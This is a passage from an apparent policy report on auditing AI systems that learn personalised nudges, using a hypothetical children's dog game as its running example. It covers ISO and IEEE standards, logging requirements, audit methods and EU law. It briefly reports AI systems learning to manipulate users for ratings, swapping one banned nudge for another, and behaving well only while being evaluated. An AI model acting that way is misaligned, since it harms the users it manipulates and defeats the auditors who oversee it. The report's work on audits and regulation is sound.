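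National standards bodies then collected comments in what they call an enquiry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 7 September 2026 as the closing date for the international draft. ISO lists it at the enquiry phase, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from LSD, the Lithuanian standards body, shows that a formal vote is still to come. Companies and auditors can therefore consult only a draft until the standard is finished.

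In its summary, ISO promises requirements for designing responsible AI-enhanced nudges, along with key indicators. It intends the document for organisations that develop or use such nudges and for bodies that protect consumers and workers. The summary does not mention the third-party audits promised in the first proposal or the exclusion of designed nudges, although the full draft may address either.

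The contents list that DIN publishes outlines the procedure more fully. A company describes its AI system and its aims, which goes further than the 94 questions. It looks for nudges, examines the choice architecture and identifies risks with experts from several fields. It then declares its AI-enhanced nudges and its strategy for them, assesses the ethical risks against a "threshold of ethical neutrality", and issues a declaration of neutrality. The last two parts cover monitoring and ways to reduce harm.

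DIN sells the text, at €76.70 for the English version, so the public can see that there is a threshold but not where it is set. The passage on the threshold takes up less than a page, and the process for detecting nudges about two pages, including a table of good and bad examples. Such examples would help staff recognise a familiar trick, but they would help with the listless dog only if somebody had already thought of its mood as a possible nudge.

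The draft also includes use cases such as coupons, delivery charges, privacy settings, account deletion and prices that depend on the customer's device. Personal prices are not strictly nudges, so the standard may end up covering more than its title suggests. That would suit an auditor of games, where offers and prices are often part of the same system.

### The unfinished IEEE standard

The engineers' association IEEE approved a project called P7008 in June 2017. Its *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* defined nudges as suggestions or manipulations "designed to influence" a user's behaviour or emotions. Read strictly, the word "designed" excludes any nudge a system finds for itself. Yet the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, a call for experts to join the project, described systems that select whom they nudge, customise the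 means and learn from the results.

Committee members also considered beneficial nudges. *Nudging Robot Engineers* (Sullins, 2021) gives two of their examples: software that notices gendered nouns and tries different nudges towards less stereotyped language, and robots that get people to wear masks and keep their distance during the COVID pandemic. In both, a person chooses the aim and the machine looks for a method that works, so even a well-meant system can arrive at a nudge that nobody reviewed.

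The newer description, in IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, fits the problem better. It covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means", whether or not anyone designed the influence. It also requires organisations to produce "specific artifacts as evidence" that they took adequate steps to prevent harm. But P7008, the project to write the standard, is still active more than nine years after it was approved. The board's decisions from June, July and September 2026 don't list it among the new standards or the withdrawn projects (IEEE, 2026).

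### The records a company would have to keep

An auditor of the dog game needs enough information to find the listless dog on her own, whether or not the company noticed it. She has to be able to reconstruct any single decision and compare it with others, which takes at least six records.

| Record | In the dog game | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Spending over seven days, with the name of whoever chose it and their reasons | Indicates what the system had an incentive to learn |
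| Inputs | Time of day, past purchases, the child's numerical profile | Reveals which children the system treated alike, and whether it used sensitive data |
| Nudge shown | The exact wording and time, plus the dog's mood, the weather and the previous evenings | Makes combinations and sequences visible |
| Alternatives | Everything else the system could have done, including nothing, and the probability of each | Allows comparison with what a similar child might have seen |
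| Response | Purchases, time played, refunds and complaints | Allows an estimate of the effect, including effects the company wasn't aiming for |
| Version | The model and settings in use at that moment | Links a change in behaviour to a change in the software |

Ganapini and Panai already ask companies to record and justify their ethical decisions, which would cover the first row if choosing an objective counts as an ethical decision. Companies would need automatic logging for the other five rows.

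A log of nudges has to include everything the system can vary, even what the designers consider background detail. If the company saved only the text of its offers, the auditor would see 600,000 requests for blankets and toys a day but not the dog's mood. The log also has to cover the full range of responses, because a company that logs purchases but not refunds will record only its successes.

Records of the alternatives are the easiest to leave out and the hardest to recover later. To estimate the listless dog's uplift, the auditor needs similar children who were shown a cheerful dog at random. If every child who plays before school gets a listless dog, even a perfect log contains no such comparison. The company therefore has to randomise some choices and record them, and auditors need statistical tests to tell a real difference from chance.

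Recording the version is awkward for a system that updates after every response, since it may have thousands of versions a day. Engineers can save a complete copy each night and log the updates in order, which lets them rebuild the system as it was at any moment. They could then rerun a decision with one input changed, for example to see whether a child who plays in the evening would also have been shown a listless dog. This would establish whom the system was targeting, though it would not explain why the dog's sadness leads to blanket sales.

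At two kilobytes per decision, records of the game's 600,000 decisions a day would take up 1.2 gigabytes, or about 440 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A large video platform makes far more decisions and might keep complete records for only a random sample of users. The auditor should set the rule for drawing that sample, because a company that chose it could leave out users whose records it did not want examined.

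A log like this is also a detailed profile of each child, so it brings back the conflict over privacy. The company can replace names with codes, restrict access to auditors and a few engineers, and keep the log out of its training data. It should also delete old entries, but not too soon. If it keeps them for 90 days and the auditor visits once a year, three-quarters of the year's decisions will be gone before the auditor sees them.

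## How auditors can measure influence

Complete records would show an auditor what a system did to each user, but not what the user would have done without it. Analysts used to estimate the effect of recommenders by counting the page views that came from clicks on recommendations, and concluded that recommenders produced roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why the true share is probably lower. Some people who look at winter gloves on Amazon and click on a recommended hat would have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommender did not cause those visits.

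Auditors have five main ways to find a better comparison.

| Method | Access it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out group | The company has to run it | How a nudge or an update changes real users' behaviour |
| Test accounts | None from the company | What the platform shows to a given kind of user |
| Donated data | Willing users | What real people saw and did |
| Browser tool | Willing users on desktop computers | How people respond to a ranking that the auditor designed |
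| Similar-users test | Permission to run the company's algorithm on chosen inputs | Whether a difference between two users changes what they see |

### Held-out groups

A company can use a held-out group to test either a single reminder or a whole recommender. This is the most direct way to measure influence on real users, but only the company can run the test.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually large test of this kind, which Netflix ran on 8.56 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement engineers released. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 per cent.

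These figures measure the effect of two months of engineering, not the whole influence of a system that accounts for about 80 per cent of viewing on Netflix. Aridor and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that returning to the main algorithm of ten years earlier would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4 per cent. Netflix could measure the system's whole influence directly by withholding personalisation from a group of subscribers, but it would have to give them what it considers a worse service. The test also combined many changes, so it can't show which of them mattered.

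An auditor's conclusion also depends on which outcome they measure. People with the improved recommender gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs up in total, but to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, perhaps because they had started some they would otherwise have skipped. An auditor who counted only the total would miss the drop in share.

### Test accounts

Without the company's help, auditors can open their own accounts, use software to imitate a certain kind of user, and record what the platform shows. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Each account searched for one side of a debate and watched 25 videos on it, so that TikTok could learn its interests. A day later, it began spending an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for 15 days, while a separate program predicted which videos would interest such a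 user. The results depend partly on that program, because every video the account watches reinforces its profile.

How auditors set up a test account can also affect what it sees. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran automated browsers on computers in the country, set the language to Kyrgyz and used each simulated user only once so that one run could not affect the next. Most earlier audits of TikTok used its website, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a way to run test accounts in the mobile app. Auditors can use such accounts to check claims like the complaint from some TikTok users that the "Not Interested" button doesn't stop similar videos from appearing.

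Auditors can also use test accounts to study advertising. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) varies the price of the device and the account's behaviour to see whether either changes the advertisements on TikTok. It also cites earlier work in which 83 per cent of the videos on a child's feed were not meant for children. But according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, such research has concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries and on English, and has often represented users too simply.

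In the virtual dog game, test accounts could expose the hidden nudge without any of the company's records. The auditor would have some automated players check on the dog before school and others only in the evening, then compare how often each group found it listless. But this would work only if she thought to vary the time of play and record the dog's mood.

With an ordinary test account, auditors also can't tell whether the recommender or the account's programmed choices led it to a given video. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated these two influences in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, with extra weight on heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the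 same evidence about all four.

Then the accounts diverged. One watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always took the top suggestion in YouTube's sidebar, a third picked at random from the sidebar, and a fourth picked at random from the homepage. Suppose the real person's next 60 videos included 20 partisan ones, and the account that followed the top suggestion got 12. An ordinary audit would report that YouTube had recommended 12 partisan videos. Comparing the two accounts also shows that this person would have watched fewer partisan videos by following YouTube's top suggestions.

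Hosseinmardi and colleagues found this pattern on average, and it was strongest for the most partisan viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

The method has two weaknesses as a measure of influence. First, the real people had been using YouTube with its recommendations on, so their histories already reflected those recommendations as well as their own preferences. Second, an automated account has no tastes or opinions to change, so it can record what YouTube offers but not whether months of those offers would make somebody want more of the same.

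The researchers also made practical compromises. The accounts compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected YouTube's response. The histories came only from desktop computers, and the researchers scored the politics of whole channels rather than individual videos.

### Data donated by users

Users can give auditors their data by downloading their history from a platform or by installing a program that records what appears on their screens. Unlike test accounts, these users are real people with long histories, and auditors can ask them how they felt about what they saw.

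The browser extension in Stray and colleagues' ranking experiment collected this kind of data, recording 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares real users' feeds on Twitter, before it became X, with the algorithm on and off. It presents the result as a description of what users experienced, not as a strict estimate of the algorithm's effect beyond their own preferences.

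A donated viewing history lists the videos a person watched, but not the ones the platform offered and the person ignored. A screen recording also shows the ignored videos, but not the items the system considered and left out. Neither contains the prediction behind the system's choice, or what the person would have done if the system had chosen differently.

Auditors can't always fill these gaps later. Some platforms let researchers request data through an interface, and *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares the data these interfaces return with the posts shown to test accounts. The researchers used the accounts to collect posts from TikTok before and just after the American election of 2024, and from Instagram around the German election of 2025. By the time they queried the interfaces, between March and June 2025, users had deleted or hidden some posts and moderators had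 removed others. Companies can also withdraw access. YouTube's interface, for example, no longer lets researchers trace chains of recommendations.

Donors are volunteers, so they may differ from other users. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 62 per cent of those leaned towards the Democrats. If a nudge affects one user in 50, a sample of 1,000 donors would include about 20 affected users, or fewer if those users were less willing to take part.

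### Tools that reorder a live feed

Auditors can also use a browser extension to change volunteers' feeds before they see them, which allows an experiment without the platform's involvement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind on X during the 2024 US election campaign.

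When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, and the server marked posts with at least four of them. The server moved marked posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed the same. The first posts took about three seconds longer to load in every group, so the delay could not reveal which group a participant was in.

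The researchers left all feeds unchanged for three days to get a baseline, then changed them for seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 74 per cent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Moving hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91 per cent and, as mentioned earlier, made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. Adding hostile posts made people about 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite results make it more likely that the posts themselves caused the changes in feeling.

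Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension could only rearrange posts X had already sent to the browser. They had no access to X's full stock of posts, so to add hostile ones they had to take them from other participants' feeds. The experiment therefore compares X's ranking with two alternatives the researchers designed, and doesn't measure the total influence of X's personalisation. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and an auditor could not use one like it on a phone game.

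Auditors do not need an extension where a platform lets users turn personalisation off. Gauthier and colleagues used X's own setting for their experiment, which had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Bocconi University. This method is simpler, but the platform decides which alternatives exist and can remove them.

### Comparing similar users

An auditor can check whether a system treats two similar users differently, instead of measuring how people respond. Cen and Shah (2020) designed such a test in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*. It checks compliance with rules such as one that advertisements must not depend on a user's sexual orientation. The auditor invents two users who are identical except for that characteristic, runs the platform's algorithm on both and compares the feeds. The auditor doesn't need real users, personal data or knowledge of how the algorithm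 works internally.

The test summarises each feed by a set of numbers, θ for one user and θ′ for the other. The algorithm fails if

(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side measures the difference between the feeds. The Fisher information matrix, I(θ), gives more weight to a difference that stands out clearly in that kind of feed. On the right, m is the number of items in each feed, r is the number of values that summarise each feed, and ε is the false-alarm risk the auditor accepts. The term χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) comes from a standard statistical table.

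Suppose an auditor invents two children for the dog game, identical except that one plays before school, and has the system generate 200 evenings for each. The auditor summarises each child's feed by the share of evenings on which the dog is listless, p for one child and p′ for the other. The left side then becomes (p − p′)² / (p(1 − p)), and with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the right side is 2/200 × 3.84, or about 0.038. If the dog is listless on 10 per cent of evenings for the first child and 18 per cent for the second, the left side is 0.08² / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.071. This is greater than the right side, so the system fails.

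If the shares were 50 and 58 per cent, the left side would be 0.026 and the system would pass, although the gap is still 8 percentage points. When both outcomes are common, the feed is more varied and a given gap stands out less. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because a platform can pass the test more easily by showing everyone more varied content. For instance, if medical advice must not depend on politics, the platform could give left-wing and right-wing users advice from both kinds of source. But a company could also add variety to conceal a difference.

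The test is also easier to pass when feeds are short. With 20 evenings instead of 200, the limit rises to 0.38, and the system would pass even at 10 and 28 per cent. The auditor should therefore decide how many items to request.

Cen and Shah prove that if an algorithm passes the audit, a person would make almost indistinguishable decisions after seeing either feed. This holds even for a user who believes everything in the feed. The proof requires long feeds whose items the system draws independently, but in the dog game, several listless evenings in a row increase sales. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the approach beyond independent draws.

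A harmful system can still pass the test. For example, it would pass if the dog were listless for every child on nine evenings out of ten, because the two feeds would match. The auditor must also know which characteristic to vary. A test that compared boys with girls would not detect a nudge aimed at children who play before school.

### Why averages hide targeted influence

Experiments on real users have a similar problem, because they usually report an average effect. Suppose an auditor compares daily use of an app in two randomly chosen groups, one with a personalised system and one without. Daily use has a standard deviation of 45 minutes, so individuals differ a great deal whatever the system does. The number of users needed in each group, or arm, is

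n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (45 / effect)²

where the effect is in minutes. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, which means that a system with no effect would cause a false alarm one time in 20. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning that the test will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

If the system adds one minute a day for every user, the auditor needs about 31,800 users per arm to detect the effect. If it adds 20 minutes a day for 2 per cent of users and nothing for the rest, the average effect is only 0.4 minutes (0.02 × 20), and the auditor needs about 198,000 users per arm.

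| Whom the auditor tests | Average effect | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the system affects all users slightly | 1 minute | 31,800 |
| Everyone, if it affects only 2 per cent | 0.4 minutes | 198,000 |
| An age group in which it affects 10 per cent | 2 minutes | 7,900 |
| Only the affected 2 per cent | 20 minutes | 80 |

If the auditor can identify the 2 per cent in advance, she needs about 80 of them per arm, assuming that their use varies as much as other people's. She could find those 160 people in a pool of 8,000 users. If she cannot identify them, she would need nearly 400,000 participants. Adjusting for how much each person used the app beforehand would reduce this number, but it would still be far more than any of the independent experiments described above recruited.

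A very large company can run the test on everyone, but the average result may still mislead. An average increase of 0.4 minutes (24 seconds) a day looks harmless, but it could mean that every user stayed 24 seconds longer or that a few stayed much longer.

An auditor therefore needs access to what the system has inferred about users, not only their ages and locations. This includes their numerical profiles, the groups the system puts them in and any predictions of uplift. A system that targets people by how they respond has already largely identified those it can influence most. The auditor could take the 2 per cent of users with the highest predicted uplift, withhold the nudge from a random half of them and see whether those who still receive it stay longer.

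Access to the inferences helps even if nobody knows which group to suspect. Suppose the profiles divide users into 50 groups of equal size, and the nudge affects one of them. Testing all 50 at 5 per cent significance would produce two or three false alarms by chance, so the auditor uses a stricter threshold of 0.1 per cent. She then needs about 173 users per arm in each group, or 17,300 in total. She must also form the groups from data collected before the test. If she picked the heaviest users afterwards, she might be selecting people because of the effect she is measuring.

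This approach could still miss people whose vulnerability doesn't match any group in the profiles. Even so, a company that gave auditors only average results, or only broad categories such as age, would make targeted influence very hard to find.

### Limits that remain

None of these methods has a neutral version of the system to compare with. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and the accounts a user follows may reflect earlier recommendations, as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), TikTok shows comments only in the order its algorithm sets, so users cannot switch to a chronological version. A virtual dog in a game also has no neutral setting, because it must always be in some mood.

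*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes letting users choose the baseline, such as a chronological timeline. The auditor then checks that the platform's selection contains similar information to that baseline. This lets users decide what their own feeds are compared with, but the system may already have influenced which accounts they follow.

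Timing also makes influence hard to measure. Piccardi and colleagues measured opinions the day after their experiment ended. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky, ranking by engagement changed what people saw more reliably than what they did. However, two months may be too short for behaviour to change.

Companies' own experiments are also mostly short. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, where experiments typically last between three days and three months. The experts agreed that long-term effects rarely go in the opposite direction to short-term ones, and a review of 200 tests at Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of cases.

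The exceptions include changes to content quality, which matter a great deal to auditors. When Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, they were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform at first, but more than the control group after a year. A short test would have favoured showing more clickbait and sending more notifications.

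The problem with a long test is that the system changes during it. Engineers release updates, and a contextual bandit keeps learning even without them. If it learns from both groups, the nudged group's responses can affect what the other group sees. The test may also alter the system, as the bedtime reminders did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The company could freeze a copy for the held-out group, as Netflix did, but that copy becomes less like the product everyone else uses.

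Outsiders can't test earlier versions of a system. YouTube changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results don't show whether earlier complaints about it were right.

Privacy limits what auditors can collect. A feed that a user donates to an auditor contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part, and a system's guesses about who is easy to influence would be useful to a fraudster. One solution is for the auditor to write the analysis and the company to run it on its own computers, releasing only totals for each group. The rules for releasing totals need care, because a company that refused to report on groups of fewer than 1,000 people would block a test on 160 people that could reveal a nudge.

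Companies decide which of their experiments to run, continue and publish. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and outsiders hear about very few of them. Teams tend to stop tests early if the effects are very large, good or bad, so the long-running tests are not a fair sample of all tests. Staff can also improve a measure without improving what it stands for. For example, if a company judges a change by whether people are active after seven days, a team can send them a notification every seventh day.

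The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, wants platforms to keep held-out groups for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. That would keep tests from being too short, but a company could still choose harmless outcomes to measure. An auditor could limit this by choosing some experiments at random from the company's full register and naming the outcomes and groups before seeing any results. Without such checks, outsiders can miss a lot. The early results of Facebook's clickbait experiment, for example, come from an internal document that later appeared in a public archive.

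## What the law requires

An auditor who finds a harmful nudge still needs a law that forbids it and an authority that can make the company stop. A law that required proof of intent to manipulate users would not cover nudges that a system learned on its own. European Union law largely avoids this problem because its main rules on manipulation cover effects on people as well as intentions. But these rules differ widely in how much harm an authority has to prove.

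The EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and consumer law already apply to personalised nudging by AI systems. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing a central part of consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. Shortly before that, it proposed a separate law to protect children online, the EU KIDS Act.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including systems that influence people through subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets them. Authorities have to judge each case on its facts.

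According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that it appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result.
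- The changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

In the Commission's view, the ban can cover a nudge that nobody planned, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. A technique counts as purposefully manipulative if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if no human intended this. A system might learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation. It might also learn that manipulation earns better ratings from people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees that the ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate.

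The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, provided that the supplier has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is likely. It is unclear how this applies to a system that learns. If the puzzle game repeats narrow defeats because they keep players from leaving, the manipulation is hard to call incidental. An authority could check whether the system stops producing narrow defeats once they no longer have that effect, which is the test of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss. A court could still read "purposefully" more literally than the Commission does. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

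Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, an approach borrowed from consumer law. A video feed that keeps 2 per cent of its users up late but does not affect the rest could pass this test, just as average results in experiments hide targeted influence. The European Commission therefore allows authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is personalised, though someone must first identify those individuals.

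An authority only has to show that distortion is likely, not that it has already happened. It can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about the system's real-life effects. The Commission's example is a chatbot that is supposed to encourage healthy habits but pushes some vulnerable users to exercise without resting or drinking water. If the company took no adequate precautions, the ban applies even though nobody there intended this.

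The company's defence may depend on what it could reasonably have foreseen and what it did about it. The experiments described earlier make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a system to exploit human weaknesses. The Commission encourages companies to follow industry standards, which could give the unfinished ISO/IEC 25029 some legal weight. It also accepts that a system's opacity may affect whether a causal link is found, but does not explain in whose favour. If opacity helped the company, companies would have less reason to keep good records.

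The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns to recognise when somebody is evaluating it, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique that the Act may prohibit if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The example is relevant to anyone who uses test accounts to evaluate a system.

### How much harm is enough

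The AI Act's requirement of significant harm excludes far more nudges than the question of intent does. The Act doesn't define significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission wants authorities to consider how severe the harm is, whether it builds up or combines with other harms, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts.

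The Commission notes that addictive design may cause anxiety and depression, which may lead to insomnia. Brief, reversible effects count for less unless they recur often. A feed that kept someone awake for an extra hour once would not qualify, but one that did so most nights for a year might.

Many systems fall below the threshold. The Commission's examples include a music service that infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, as long as it avoids playing too many depressing ones, and a companion app that holds people's attention by seeming human, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy dependency. The published tests of Douyin's notifications and iFood's discounts also report nothing close to significant harm, though they weren't designed to detect it.

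The number of people affected by a nudge is relevant under Article 5, but the Commission insists that the effect on individuals must always be significant. A nudge that makes a million people waste one euro each would therefore probably be lawful under that article, despite the total loss.

Harm that accumulates slowly is also hard to prevent. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers such harm, but doubts that the Act will stop a chatbot from worsening somebody's mental health over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. He also thinks that telling users they are talking to an AI is not enough. People can become attached to a chatbot anyway, and he points to evidence that such labels can even increase their trust.

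This ban does not cover persuasion, even when it is harmful. The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation largely by how open the influence is. Recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on preferences that users control are persuasion. An advertising system is manipulative if it secretly infers people's emotions, then offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The puzzle game's offers to frustrated players fall between these examples, because the timing is hidden but the price is the same for everyone. A company that doesn't know which nudges its system uses will find it hard to show that it was open about them.

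### Children and other vulnerable people

A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It does not require proof that the system weakened the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves.

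One of the European Commission's examples of a banned system is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The possible harms include lost sleep, worse concentration and poor results at school. The ban also covers systems that are addictive without being designed to be. It doesn't cover games in general, or efforts to engage children that respect their autonomy and don't seriously harm them.

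The Commission recommends a precautionary approach to children where the evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is significant. This could determine whether authorities act soon, since no comparable trial has isolated the effect of personalised ranking on children, and that evidence might take years to arrive.

The ban is less useful against a system that finds weaknesses outside the listed groups. It does not cover loneliness, for instance, because anybody can be lonely, although the ban on manipulative techniques may still apply. It also does not cover targeting by loosely related facts such as the model of someone's phone, but targeting by postcode can count if the postcode closely matches a protected characteristic. A nudge generated by the system itself might target people who play late and tap quickly, and an authority would then have to show that this pattern closely tracks their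 age or poverty.

A system that disadvantages poorer people by accident, because of biased data, is not automatically exploiting them. That changes if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does not correct it. An audit report that informs a company of the problem can therefore change its legal position.

### Who enforces the AI Act and what they can see

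National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce these bans. They can start a case themselves or act on a complaint. If a case involves more than one country, the national authority has to inform the Commission and the other countries' authorities, and the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

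Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, not only the people affected. This is important for self-generated nudges because users rarely notice them. A researcher who finds a pattern using test accounts could report it to an authority. But the right to complain does not include access to the company's logs, so an outside auditor may have to make the initial case without them.

The company that provides an AI system has to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and the company that uses the system must not bypass them. Each has to take the measures within its control. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it from the bans. When one company trains a model and another sets its objective, an authority would still have to work out which of them could have prevented the harm.

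### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, including social media platforms and search engines. Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban has a large exception for practices already covered by consumer law or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Those laws therefore govern much of what a platform does to sell things to people.

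The Act also bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and from using sensitive personal data to target advertisements at anyone.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act give very large platforms and search engines a broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The Commission has made addictive design a priority in enforcing the Act. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. But in their brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), they object that the Act does not directly address these harmful designs.

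For self-generated nudges, a duty to assess risks has an advantage over a list of forbidden designs, because a platform has to consider how its service affects people even if nobody has identified a particular trick. But as with the audit questions, the platform has to find the risk first.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 gives consumers general protection against misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices before, during and after a sale. An authority doesn't have to prove that a practice changed what anyone did, only that it is likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. The test isn't statistical, so it sets no fixed share of consumers who must be affected. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's judgement.

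Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, consumer law doesn't require significant harm. A nudge that makes a million people waste one euro each could therefore break consumer law without breaching Article 5.

The Digital Fairness Act would keep the substance of this Directive and add rules for digital services. The European Commission argues in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the Directive predates personalisation, in-app purchases and the attention economy. The proposed Act is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state and replace the 27 national laws that implement the Directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that the Act's title is misleading, because the law would also cover unfair practices offline.

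Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the wording resembles the Digital Services Act's. However, the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only platforms.

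"Operating" is the most useful word here for dealing with self-generated nudges, because a company operates its interface even if software decides what appears on it. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody designed the nudge. It might instead argue that a level's difficulty is part of the game, not the interface. The authority would then have to rely on the general ban on unfair practices, which isn't limited to interfaces.

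The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision consumer law protects. An authority could therefore object to a feed that keeps people watching even if they never buy anything. Sibony and colleagues describe this as a clarification of how existing law is now understood.

They also welcome the proposal's recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the draft text covers only circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might meet that standard, but losing a puzzle by one move almost certainly would not, even though a system could learn to sell to people at that moment.

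A new blacklist would list deceptive designs that are always unfair. A leaked draft listed ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add others without a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this, but want the power to cover the rest of the list of banned practices. A blacklist works well for known tricks, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. But it can't include a combination of timing, difficulty and music that no person has noticed, so authorities would have to use the general ban against such combinations.

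Article 29 would prohibit any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. This might help when a system replaces one forbidden nudge with another, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. A company that removed the original nudge but kept the same objective would have to explain why it hadn't expected a substitute. Courts would have to decide whether the replacement counts as the company's "conduct".

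### Personalised advertisements, prices and games

Article 12 of the proposal would extend the Digital Services Act's limits on targeted advertising to other traders. Those traders couldn't use profiling to target ads at someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or use sensitive data such as health information to target ads. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

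Neither article would require a trader to collect more personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable, so traders would not have to profile children in order to protect them. But a company could say it didn't know some users were children, even though its software had in effect separated them from adults. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes these rules as narrower than the headlines suggest, and notes that the proposal leaves methods of checking age to the KIDS Act.

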